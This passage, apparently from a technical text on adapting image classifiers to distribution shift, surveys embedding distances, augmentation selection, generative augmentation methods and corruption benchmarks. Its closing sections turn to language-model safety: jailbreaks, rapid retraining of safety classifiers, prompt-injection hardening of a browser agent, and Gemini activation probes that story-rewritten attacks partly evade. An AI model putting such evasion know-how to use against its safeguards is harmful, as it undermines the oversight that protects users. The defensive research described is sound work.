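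Studies of image generators show that this problem occurs in practice. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), researchers selected generated images so that an ImageNet classifier assigned them the same mix of labels as the real ones. This improved the FID by about 10%. The improvement was much smaller with an encoder that had never trained on ImageNet labels, and the paper concludes that the images were not clearly better. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) compares two generators of celebrity portraits and finds that the one with the worse pictures had the better FID, because its mix of predicted classes was closer to that of the real portraits.

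The choice of encoder therefore matters. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) suggests that CLIP could be less sensitive to classes than an encoder trained on ImageNet labels. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting a shift and found that statistical tests on the outputs of a pretrained classifier worked best. Detecting a shift is easier than choosing a remedy, since any consistent difference is enough to detect one.

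An encoder's embeddings may also fail to capture the feature that changes. An encoder trained with strong colour jitter will have learned to ignore colour, so every stain augmentation will look equally good. Mintun and colleagues trained their encoder with only the standard augmentations for this reason. A team can check for this problem by randomly splitting its training photographs into groups the size of the target sample and measuring the distances between the groups. If the target sample is no further from the training photographs than these groups are from one another, either the embeddings don't capture the shift or the sample is too small to show it.

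Agreement between two encoders is weaker evidence than it seems, because both can fail in the same cases. Mintun and colleagues repeated their experiment with another type of network and found similar correlations, including similar weaknesses. For brightness, the correlation was only 0.27 with one encoder and 0.08 with the other.

### Measuring accuracy on labelled target examples

A team that can label its target photographs could skip the embeddings, train a model with each candidate augmentation and count each model's errors on those photographs. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) calls testing on a small labelled subset of the test data the most effective way to select an augmentation. Such a test measures performance on the target data directly, and it also catches augmentations that change images so much that their labels no longer fit.

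The drawback is the standard error, about 9 percentage points for 20 examples at 80% accuracy. Comparing two models on the same photographs helps somewhat, because only the photographs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose that one model is right on 80% of target photographs and another on 85%, with only the better one right on 10% and only the worse one right on 5%. With 20 photographs, the standard error of the difference is

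$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10+0.05-0.05^2}{20}}\approx0.086,$$

or 8.6 points, for a true difference of 5. The team would need about 236 photographs to bring it down to 2.5 points. If it tested the two models on separate sets of photographs, it would need 460 in each.

Trying many candidates also inflates the best score. If ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors, the highest of their scores on 20 photographs will average about 93%. The team therefore needs other labelled photographs to estimate how the chosen model will perform.

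Twenty labelled photographs are still enough to rule out a very poor model, because one with a true accuracy of 40% will almost always do visibly worse than one with 80%. The team can first use embedding distances to reduce dozens of candidates to a few, which takes no labels and no training of new models. It can then use the labelled photographs to check that none of the remaining candidates fails badly.

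Computing distances is not always faster than training, though. For the small CIFAR-10 networks, Mintun and colleagues took up to an hour on one graphics processor to collect the embeddings for the MSD, about as long as training one network. Using distances saves more time with big models, since their ImageNet networks each took about 20 hours to train on eight processors.

### Choosing from the training domains alone

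Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, propose a method that needs no target data and is based on a causal explanation of spurious features. A hidden factor, such as the country where a photograph was taken, influences both the animal and the landscape, so cows tend to appear on green pastures and camels in deserts. Moving cows to the desert and photographing them there could break this association. An augmentation can have the same effect if it changes only the features that depend on the domain.

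They state this condition as an equation. Let $h_d$ be the features that the domain causes, $h_y$ the features that the label causes, and $f_X$ the process that turns both into an image. An augmentation simulates an intervention if

$$\text{aug}\big(f_X(h_d,h_y)\big)=f_X\big(\text{do}(h_d),h_y\big),$$

where $\text{do}(h_d)$ means replacing the domain features with random values. In other words, editing the finished photograph must give the same result as changing the scene before taking it. Akbar and colleagues later called this a soft intervention, because it perturbs the mechanism that produces the input instead of fixing the input at a chosen value.

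Nobody can verify the equation for real photographs, so Ilse and colleagues test it indirectly. For each of ten common augmentations, they train a classifier to recognise which training domain an augmented image comes from, and measure its accuracy on held-out images from those domains. A good augmentation should make the domain hard to recognise. They select the augmentation with the lowest classifier accuracy, averaged over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

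This worked well on a set of digits that differed between domains by a rotation of 0, 30, 60 or 90 degrees. Random rotation lowered the domain accuracy to 65%, while every other augmentation left it at 89% or more. A network trained with random rotations averaged 95.9% on the domain left out of training, compared with 85.7% without augmentation. The method also found a suitable range of rotation, since rotations of up to 15 degrees in either direction left the domain accuracy at 93%, while rotations through the full circle lowered it to 52%.

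The selected augmentations also did well in two other tests, but they were selected by tiny margins. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, the domain accuracy was between 96.0% and 97.0% for all ten augmentations. The program selected changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which raised the average accuracy on the unseen style from 67.1% to 74.9%. Rotation was excluded by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, although Ilse and colleagues found that it drastically lowers accuracy on PACS. They also averaged the domain accuracies over all four choices of test style before selecting, so images from each test style had already influenced the selection.

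The other test used coloured digits. The colour predicts the label in both training domains, but the relation reverses in the test domain. Changing the hue and shifting the digits sideways raised the test accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1%. Yet the domain accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.4% for every augmentation, and the two top-ranked augmentations led by only a few thousandths of a point. The two training domains differ only in how often the colour disagrees with the label, 20% in one and 10% in the other. Even a perfect domain classifier could not exceed 52.5%, so domain accuracy gave very little basis for choosing among the augmentations.

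Selecting augmentations was nonetheless far better than using all ten together. Training with all ten gave 58.8% on PACS, which was lower than training with none, and 70.5% on the rotated digits.

Hiding the domain can also remove useful features. An augmentation that blanks out the image would give the lowest domain accuracy, so Ilse and colleagues restrict the strength of each candidate in advance. They acknowledge that an augmentation may damage features that depend on the label. In simulations with five domain features and five label features, perturbing at least three of the domain features reduced the error overall, even when the augmentation also perturbed some label features. But their method treats every difference between domains as misleading. For camera traps, pasting animals onto any background should hide the camera better than pasting them only onto backgrounds where their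 species lives, so the method would probably choose the first option. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, pasting onto any background did slightly worse on new cameras.

*ActiveAugment* describes another way to select augmentations without a target sample. It generates several augmented versions of each image and trains on those that make the current model uncertain and move the embedding furthest. Unlike the procedure above, which favors images close to the target, this method favors images far from the source. It may make a model more robust to changes in general, but it can't identify which changes the new site will bring.

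### Rehearsing the choice on a known domain

A team with several labelled domains can test how reliable a ranking is before using it. It sets aside one training camera, draws 20 photographs from it as a pretend target sample, and ranks the candidate augmentations by distance. It then trains a model with each candidate on the remaining cameras and measures its accuracy on all of the set-aside camera's other photographs. Since these photographs have labels and may number in the thousands, the true order of the candidates is much clearer than it will be at the new site.

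The team needs to train the models only once for each camera set aside, so it can repeat the draw of 20 photographs hundreds of times with little extra computation. The repeated draws show how often the ranking picks one of the better candidates with that encoder, distance and sample size. The team can also draw samples with an unusual mix of species, or only from a single week, to see how much worse the ranking gets. If the distance does no better than picking at random on cameras the team already knows, the team should choose by domain knowledge instead and use the new photographs to check the result.

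## Generating training data from a few target samples

Ranking a fixed list of augmentations by distance to the target doesn't help if none of them produces images like the target's. A developer can then use the target samples to create a new transformation, by finding a direction in which to shift the source images, altering an image generator, or training an editing network. Another option is to mix source and target embeddings without generating any images.

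### Moving images along the gap between two domains

The mean-embedding distance is the length of the vector that leads from the average source embedding to the average target embedding. Wang, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Gap Embeddings for Generative Dataset Augmentation*, use the vector itself. For $n$ source images $x_i$ and $m$ target images $t_j$, it is

$$\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(t_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i),$$

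where $\phi$ is the image encoder of CLIP. If the source contains photographs and the target contains paintings, adding $\Delta$ to the embedding of a photographed dog should give roughly the embedding of a painted dog.

Their method, DoGE, turns the result back into a picture with Stable UnCLIP. This is a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and it accepts a CLIP image embedding as its instructions. The new image is

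$$x'=G\big(\phi(x)+C\Delta+\varepsilon\big),$$

where $G$ is the generator, $C$ is a strength that averages between 1.0 and 1.5 depending on the task, and $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise for variety. The basic method trains nothing. The target images need no labels, and $x'$ keeps the label of $x$.

Two optional steps improve the generated images. A program called ControlNet makes the generator follow the edges or depths in the original image, so that objects keep their shape. During training, a filter skips any generated image that the current classifier mislabels with more than 90% confidence. In a test with photographs as the source and paintings as the target, accuracy was 32.9% without generated images, 38.6% with the basic method, 40.3% with ControlNet, and 41.3% with both ControlNet and the filter.

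The filter can't distinguish a bad image from a useful one that is hard for the classifier. If the classifier relies on a spurious feature, it will be confidently wrong about the images that could correct it. DoGE's filter skips an image only for the current step, so the image can return once the classifier has improved.

In another experiment, Wang, Chung and colleagues tested the effect of a spurious feature. They trained a classifier to recognise perceived gender from 1,000 men with glasses and 1,000 women without, and tested it on men without glasses and women with them. Its accuracy was 38.0%, worse than guessing. They then calculated a separate $\Delta$ for each class from ten source and ten target images and generated 1,000 new images per class, which raised accuracy to 67.2%. Repeating the 20 target images for each class gave 53.8%, and applying RandAugment to the repeated images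 gave 62.4%. Standard edits to a few target images therefore gave most of the improvement.

DoGE also improved a classifier of land use in satellite images. Given 64 images from each period, it raised accuracy on recent images of the Americas from 64.7% to 78.9%. DATUM, an earlier method that fine-tunes a generator on crops of the target images, reached 78.4%, so DoGE's advantage there is that it needs no fine-tuning.

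A single $\Delta$ for all classes is unreliable if the two samples contain different mixes of classes. In the earlier example with coyotes and foxes, DoGE would move every image in the wrong direction unless it calculated the gap within each class, which requires labels.

### Adapting a generator to one image

*Target-Aware Generative Augmentations for Single-Shot Adaptation* (Thopalli, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2023) describes SiSTA, a method that needs only one unlabelled target image, along with a classifier and an image generator from the source domain. The generator comes from a StyleGAN, a type of generative adversarial network. In these, one network, the generator, turns lists of random numbers into images, and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. In a StyleGAN, the generator's early layers mostly determine an image's content and the later layers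 its style.

The program first looks for the internal code $w$ whose image comes closest to the target image $t$. If $t$ is a cartoon face and the generator has learned from photographs, this image will be a realistic face with similar features. The program then adjusts the generator's parameters $\Theta$ so that the same code produces something like the cartoon:

$$\min_{\Theta}\sum_{\ell}\big\|H_\ell(G(w;\Theta))-H_\ell(t)\big\|_1 .$$

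Here $H_\ell$ is the output of the discriminator's layer $\ell$. Training on one image is unstable, so at each of 300 steps the program replaces the style part of $w$ with random values. After these steps, other codes also produce cartoon-like faces.

Thopalli and colleagues generate 1,000 images this way. To vary the style further, they set the weakest activations in some of the later layers to zero or replace them with those of the original generator, which gives images partway between source and target. The images have no labels, so an existing adaptation method fine-tunes the source classifier on its own predictions, encouraging it to treat images with similar embeddings alike.

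The reported average gains on 19 facial attributes, such as blond hair, were 4.4 points for a painterly filter, 7.5 for a pencil-sketch filter and 17.7 for a harsher greyscale effect. These shifts suit the method unusually well because software applied the same filter to every test image, so one example shows the whole shift. Sketches drawn by different people vary much more. On real sketches, the version that sets activations to zero raised accuracy from 43.9% to 48.1%, while adapting to the entire unlabelled target set gave 55.1%.

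### Training an editing network with the classifier

*Learnable Data Augmentation for One-Shot Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Davila Carrazco, Morerio and colleagues, 2023) trains the transformation from scratch, so it does not need a generator that already works on the source domain. Its network, LearnAug-UDA, has one encoder for the content of a source image and another for the style of the target image. A decoder combines the content and style into a new image, which keeps the source image's label.

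A separate, fixed network evaluates the edited image's features. The deeper features should match those of the source image, which preserves the content, and the shallower features should match those of the target image, which transfers the style. Training alternates between updating the editor and training the classifier on newly edited images.

In a test with computer-generated images as the source and real photographs as the target, using one target photograph raised average accuracy over 12 classes from 39.8% to 48.6%. Accuracy on skateboards rose from 17.0% to 40.2%, but accuracy on aeroplanes fell from 68.9% to 59.9%.

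All three methods have results on DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, drawings and other pictures of the same kinds of object. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with each method when the labelled images are photographs:

| Target | DoGE, 345 target images | SiSTA, 1 image | LearnAug-UDA, 1 image | LearnAug-UDA, 3 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 34.6 → 44.0 | 62.3 → 63.7 | 56.8 → 61.0 | 56.8 → 62.4 |
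| Clip art | 39.1 → 45.6 | 58.6 → 61.0 | 56.6 → 56.7 | 56.6 → 58.0 |
| Sketches | 24.7 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 48.1 | 46.3 → 47.0 | 46.3 → 48.0 |

The columns cannot be used to rank the methods, because the experiments used different classifiers and SiSTA's experiments covered only the classes that also occur in ImageNet. DoGE's gains are the largest, but its classifier had the most room for improvement and its sample contained as many images as there were classes. With one target image, the gains range from almost nothing to about four points.

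### Mixing embeddings without making images

If the encoder stays fixed and only the final classifier needs retraining, there is no need to generate pictures. MixPro, which Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023) propose in *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings*, creates new embeddings directly. It requires a few labelled target examples of each class. The program pairs every source example $x_i$ with a random target example $t_j$ of the same class and calculates

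$$z_i=(1-s)\,\phi(x_i)+s\,\phi(t_j).$$

Each mixture keeps the label that its two examples share, and a linear classifier then trains on all the mixtures. The weight $s$ is the same for every pair. At $s = 0$ the classifier trains only on source data, and at $s = 1$ only on copies of the few target examples.

An embedding with a single coordinate shows the effect of mixing. Suppose the source coyotes average 0 and the source foxes average 20. A classifier fitted by least squares to equal numbers of each puts its threshold halfway, at 10. The new camera adds 4 to every embedding, so the correct threshold for its images is 14.

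The team labels two coyotes from the new camera, with embeddings 3 and 13, and two foxes, with embeddings 22 and 30. The coyotes average 8 and the foxes 26, so a classifier trained on them alone puts the threshold at 17. With $s=0.5$, mixing a source coyote at 1 with the target coyote at 13 gives $0.5\times1+0.5\times13=7$. Over all pairs, the mixed coyotes average 4 and the mixed foxes 23, which puts the threshold at 13.5, within 0.5 of the correct value.

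This sample was a lucky one, because its error of $+3$ partly cancelled the source's error of $-4$. Had the sample put the threshold at 11 instead, mixing would have moved it to 10.5, which is slightly worse. To see what happens on average, suppose that individual embeddings vary with a standard deviation of 6 and that the team has $k$ target examples of each class. The mean squared error of the threshold is then

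$$(1-s)^2\times4^2+s^2\times\frac{6^2}{2k}.$$

With $k=2$, the best weight is $16/(16+9)=0.64$. The typical error, the square root of this formula, is 4.0 with source data alone, 3.0 with the target sample alone and 2.4 with the best mixture. With 16 examples per class, the target sample alone gives 1.06 and the best mixture 1.03, so mixing barely helps. The best $s$ is larger when the shift is larger, and smaller when the target examples are noisier or fewer. Xue and colleagues reach the same conclusions in a more realistic model with many coordinates.

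With many coordinates, a classifier trained only on the target sample can also separate four photographs perfectly by details unrelated to species, such as the position of a branch. Mixing makes this harder because each target photograph appears alongside many different source photographs.

On eight datasets, including tissue slides and camera-trap photographs, Xue and colleagues compared MixPro with four other methods that use a few target labels. MixPro outperformed them by an average of 4.3 percentage points with two examples per class and 3.9 with four. One of the four, PRO², first keeps only the directions in embedding space that predict the label in the source data. This can discard a feature that matters only in the target domain, which MixPro can still learn from the target examples.

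In their main experiments, they chose $s$ and the other settings using a large labelled set from the target domain, which a builder with four photographs doesn't have. They also tried two-fold cross-validation, training on half of the target examples, testing on the other half and then swapping the halves. This reduced accuracy, usually by less than 10%. This loss can be larger than MixPro's average advantage, but MixPro still came first when they chose the competing methods' settings in the same way.

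MixPro needs the source embeddings when the target examples arrive. If the builder can't keep them, a variant stores only the average source embedding of each class and mixes the target examples with those averages. This variant did slightly worse than full MixPro but better than the other methods.

*TC-ADA* (2026) labels the regions of an image. It mixes source images with labelled target images and gradually increases the target's weight during training, so no single value of $s$ has to work for all of training.

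### General-purpose image editors

SiSTA and DoGE depend on generators that newer models have largely surpassed. Many current image editors follow written instructions, so a builder who can describe the shift may not need any target images. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested this on a military vehicle detector in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. Their 360 training photographs show 15 kinds of vehicle without camouflage, but the detector has to recognise vehicles covered with foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage.

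The researchers prompted two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2, to add camouflage to the training photographs while preserving the vehicle and the scene. On real photographs, training on the edited images raised mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects, by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Covering parts of the vehicles with black bars helped less, so the benefit did not come only from hiding parts of them.

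Written instructions worked less well for multi-spectral camouflage, which is rare in the images that general editors are trained on. For this type, Stein and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen editor on 14 pairs of images with and without camouflage. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. The gain over training without camouflage was 4.4 points, but it is much less certain than the other two gains because the test set had only 69 photographs.

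The pairs were partly artificial because nobody had photographed the same vehicle with and without camouflage. Stein and colleagues used the editor to remove the camouflage from real photographs and picked the most plausible results by hand. They then fine-tuned the editor on these pairs to add camouflage. A team with a few images from a new camera could try the same approach by removing the camera's effect from them.

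*Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) also uses LoRA to fine-tune a diffusion model on 20 to 50 real images of a rare event, then generates more training examples with it. A builder might combine such fine-tuning with DoGE, an older method. In the experiment with glasses, adding DoGE to a generator fine-tuned with LoRA raised accuracy from 56.1% to 74.3%.

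### Unrepresentative samples

A single photograph can show the effect of a filter, but not how much the photographs from one place vary. Suppose half of the new camera's photographs are infrared night shots and half are in colour. One photograph shows only one kind. Three independent photographs include both kinds 75% of the time, and five do so 94% of the time.

Davila Carrazco and colleagues ran their test on real photographs five times, each time with a randomly chosen target photograph. Accuracy on some classes varied widely between runs, and they conclude that the choice of photograph profoundly affects the generated images. Some designs are also less stable than others. An earlier version of their network, which used one encoder for both content and style, scored 39.1% on sketches with one target image and 49.2% with three. The standard deviation fell from 16.9 points to 0.2.

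If unlabelled target images are plentiful and only labels are scarce, the builder can choose which images to label. *TC-ADA* examines how the target images are distributed in embedding space and ranks them before any are labelled.

### Copying the content of the target

A method that learns from one image can't easily separate the features of the domain from those of that particular image. Davila Carrazco and colleagues found that training with a standard style-transfer loss reproduced shapes and contours from the target image, always in the same position. They reduced this by averaging features over neighbouring parts of the image before comparing them, which blurs the exact positions. With three target images, the change raised average accuracy on DomainNet from 56.6% to 57.6%. However, it lowered the accuracy of the version with a single encoder.

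DoGE can also copy content, although it uses only averages. If the source and target embeddings are equally spread out, the typical error in $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{1/m+1/n}$ times the typical distance between an image and the average of its domain. With ten images from each domain, the error is 45% of that distance, and it is the same in every generated image. If several of the ten target photographs happen to be close-ups, all the generated images will tend to look like close-ups. With 64 images from each domain, the error falls to 18%. With one target image and a large source dataset, it is about 100%, so $\Delta$ contains everything peculiar to that image.

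Generators trained from scratch on one image can memorise it. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) describes One-Shot GAN, which counters this by penalising the generator for producing images that are too similar and by using a discriminator that scores content separately from layout.

### Labels that no longer fit

The generated image may also lose the object named in its label. In DoGE, this depends partly on the strength $C$. When the gap between source and target images was a pair of glasses, doubling $C$ produced a face with two pairs. The person was still recognisable, but exaggerating a change to an image of a distant coyote could remove the coyote entirely.

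The risk is greater when the generator edits images unlike those it was trained on. *Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) compared images before and after several diffusion models had processed them. The new images largely kept the meaning of the originals on familiar source domains but often lost it on target domains. Flips preserved the meaning equally well on both. The paper attributes the loss to the generator being unable to separate noise from useful detail in unfamiliar images, so that it fills them in from its earlier training. For the same reason, Wang, Chung and colleagues warn that DoGE may struggle with medical X-rays. Editing source images towards the target is therefore safer than using a general generator to vary the few target images, although editing can also fail if the generator hasn't learned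 the target domain.

Labelling the new images automatically does not remove the problem. SiSTA depends on the source classifier's predictions, and for pencil sketches it did not improve the detection of baldness or stubble, where that classifier performed close to chance. Stein and colleagues used an existing detector to draw boxes around the vehicles in their edited images. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that a poor automatic labeller limits any model trained on its labels.

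Generated images can be useful for training even when they score poorly on image quality. DATUM's images were much further from the paintings in DomainNet than unaltered photographs were, with an FID of 219 compared with 31 (lower is better), but they raised accuracy on paintings from 34.6% to 38.2%. To find out whether generated images help, the builder therefore has to train with and without them and compare the two models on real target examples.

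### Safety classifiers for language models

Developers train language models to refuse requests for dangerous help, but some users deliberately cause a shift by looking for ways around this training, known as jailbreaks. A separate safety classifier can check each request before the model answers it, but the classifier's training data cannot include jailbreaks that nobody has seen yet.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, propose to watch for successful attempts and retrain the classifier soon after the first ones appear. They assume that the developer can recognise a harmful answer afterwards, even if it was not possible to stop it in time. The procedure has three steps:

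1. Collect one or more observed attempts of each kind.
2. Have a language model write about 1,000 variants for each kind, covering many harmful subjects.
3. Fine-tune the safety classifier on the observed attempts, the variants and ordinary harmless requests.

The variants are augmented copies labeled "misuse". This label is easier to preserve than an edited molecule's, because a misuse attempt still counts as misuse even if it would fail. A variant that no longer contains a harmful request is a greater problem, because it would teach the classifier to refuse harmless users.

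Peng and colleagues tested this with six kinds of attempt against three language models, including GPT-4o. They measured the success rate of new attempts of the same kinds and of attempts that altered those kinds in ways the training examples didn't include. After the classifier trained on variants of just one example per kind, the success rate fell from its earlier level by an average of 99.6% for similar attempts and 93.6% for altered ones.

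The fine-tuned classifier was compared with four other defences based on the same variants. Filters that search for text patterns also did very well on similar attempts, but their performance dropped much more than the fine-tuned classifier's on altered ones. A simple classifier on top of fixed embeddings had the same weakness.

Generating more variants for each observed attempt greatly improved the defence. Using a more capable model to write them had inconsistent effects across the five defences, although it helped the fine-tuned classifier.

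A classifier that refused every request would stop all misuse, so Peng and colleagues also measured refusals on ordinary questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. All five defences refused more of these questions than before. The fine-tuned classifier had the smallest increase, which they describe as minimal. They had set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate and trained it on other harmless WildChat questions, and they acknowledge that this training partly explains the result. Users whose questions differ from those in WildChat could see more wrongful refusals.

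Developers have since made rapid retraining part of their defences. When Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in 2025 to keep its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it used classifiers trained on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. It expected people to discover new jailbreaks, so it planned to detect them and keep improving the classifiers. In its report on these safeguards, Anthropic mentions several rapid-response options with different trade-offs.

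*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's next generation of classifiers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. According to Anthropic, the system refuses far fewer requests than its predecessor and adds about 1% to the computation required. To limit computation, it screens all traffic with a lightweight check of the model's internal activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. These figures describe a finished system, so they do not show how much it would gain from retraining on a few new attack attempts.

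OpenAI applies a similar idea to the agent in its Atlas browser, which can act on web pages for the user. The agent may encounter prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions in the material it reads. OpenAI trains an automated attacker to find weaknesses instead of waiting for outsiders to provide the first examples, then retrains the agent on what the attacker finds. ITPro reports that the retraining prioritizes attacks that still succeed against the current agent.

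This can prepare the agent for attacks that nobody has used in practice, but only if the automated attacker finds them or similar ones first. OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Training on variants of known attempts also protects less well against misuse that doesn't resemble anything observed.

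## Shifts that fall outside the chosen set

Image classifiers can fail on a new distortion even when it looks much like one they trained on, just as safety classifiers trained on known jailbreaks can fail on new ones. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks from scratch on distorted photographs and tested them on other distortions. The networks chose among 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

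A network trained on images with uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, recognised such images better than people did. But a network trained on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did no better than guessing on images with uniform noise, even though the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed people images degraded in twelve different ways, each for a fifth of a second. For most kinds of degradation, people made fewer errors than networks trained on ordinary photographs, although the people had presumably never practised on such images. Robustness to unfamiliar distortions is therefore possible in principle, but training networks on one distortion did not produce it.

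### Why noise training can make fog worse

Preparing a model for one shift can also make it worse at handling another. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explain this by describing images as sums of waves. Low frequencies form the broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies form the fine detail.

Many objects can be identified from either the low or the high frequencies of an image alone. In one experiment on ImageNet, networks that received only low frequencies were right more than 30% of the time, although the images looked like blobs of colour. Networks that received only high frequencies were right 50% of the time, using detail that people can hardly see. An augmentation that spoils one kind of information therefore pushes a network to rely on the other.

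Random noise mostly spoils fine detail, because photographs have little energy at high frequencies. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely on coarse, low-frequency structure, which helps against noise and many kinds of blur. But fog and low contrast mainly change that coarse structure, and the network handles them worse than one trained without noise. Yin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding disturbances of a fixed size at chosen frequencies. At the lowest frequencies, the network trained without noise made less than half as many errors as the one trained with it.

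Adversarial training, which uses small changes calculated to mislead the model, has a similar side effect. In an earlier experiment, it lowered accuracy on the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Training on low-frequency noise as well did not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the thickest. A simulation can therefore match a shift in one measured respect and still be poor training for it. The noise may have failed because it matched the strength of each frequency in fog but not how the frequencies line up. Real fog brightens a scene and flattens its contrast, while this noise adds light and dark patches at random.

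### Corruptions unlike the benchmark

If augmentations help mainly against similar corruptions, a good benchmark score may just mean that the augmentation resembles the benchmark's corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building a benchmark as unlike ImageNet-C as possible. ImageNet-C applies the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet photographs.

They adapted 30 new corruptions from filters and noise patterns available online, keeping every image recognisable to people. They then drew 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions, each about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with only standard augmentation. For each set $N$, they measured its distance from the old corruptions $O$:

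$$d(N,O)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\ \min_{c'\in O}\big\|\bar f(c)-\bar f(c')\big\|,$$

where $\bar f(c)$ is the average effect of corruption $c$ on the embeddings. Taking the minimum ensures that a new corruption counts as distant only if it is far from all the old ones. They ranked the 30 corruptions by their average contribution to this distance and kept the top ten, which include checkerboards, sparkles and ripples of light. They fixed the selection method before testing any augmentation on the result, called ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$.

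The table gives the average error in per cent on both benchmarks:

| Training | How it changes the images | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation only | Crops and flips | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | Combinations of edits found by automated search | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Replaces textures by style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds noise to square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
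| AugMix | Overlays chains of random edits | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| ANT | Adds noise trained to mislead the model | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepAugment | Alters an internal representation of the image | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Both | 41.0 | 48.3 |

A builder who compared Patch Gaussian and AugMix only on ImageNet-C would find them equally good, since each removes almost 9 points of error. On the new corruptions, AugMix still removes 5.3 points, but Patch Gaussian removes only 1.1.

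Both augmentations also helped less on the new corruptions on CIFAR-10. AugMix lowered the error by 15.9 points on the old corruptions and 11.1 on the new ones, and Patch Gaussian lowered it by 10.0 and 3.3. On one corruption, chromatic aberration (the coloured fringes that a cheap lens produces), Patch Gaussian raised the error from 42.9% to 59.5%.

Even the new averages depend heavily on which corruptions are in the set. Without two of the ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would average 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for standard augmentation. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error by 31 points on one kind of noise, but by only about 2 on a pattern called inverse sparkles.

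Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation. Three did 2 to 3 points better on the new corruptions than on the old ones, and the other two did up to about a point worse, so the new corruptions are not simply harder. Embedding distance does not fully explain the results, though, because Stylized-ImageNet resembles none of the old corruptions and still lost most of its advantage on the new ones.

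Both benchmarks consist of artificial corruptions. Two studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether robustness to these corruptions carries over to photographs with natural defects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it carries over when the artificial and natural defects are similar, and the degree of similarity could differ between the two studies' datasets, but they did not test this explanation.

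### Long prompts and misuse probes for Gemini

These image experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and most of their networks are far smaller than current models. Large-scale pretraining has generally made models more robust since then, so the losses may be smaller in current models. But the same pattern still occurs in systems built on recent models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google DeepMind foresaw the shift and still had trouble preparing for it.

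An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. It needs very little extra compute because the model already computes those activations. Researchers wanted to use probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training prompts were short, but users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

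A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 8 each, and all other tokens score 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens the average is 0.8, but in one of 900,000 tokens it is 0.0002. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but a huge number of harmless tokens can still dilute the signal.

The new design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over short stretches of text and keeps the highest. For one set of weights $\alpha_j$ and token scores $v_j$, the result is

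$$\max_t\ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where each stretch has ten tokens. In the example, the highest average is 8 regardless of how much harmless text surrounds the request.

The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is for attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories, which were in none of the probes' training data:

| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed in stories |
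|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 |
| Attention, keeping only the highest token score | 0.0 | 44.0 | 3.9 |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 |

Using only the highest-scoring token catches every attack but flags almost half of the harmless long prompts, probably because any one of a million tokens can trigger a false alarm. Averaging over ten tokens removes most of these false alarms.

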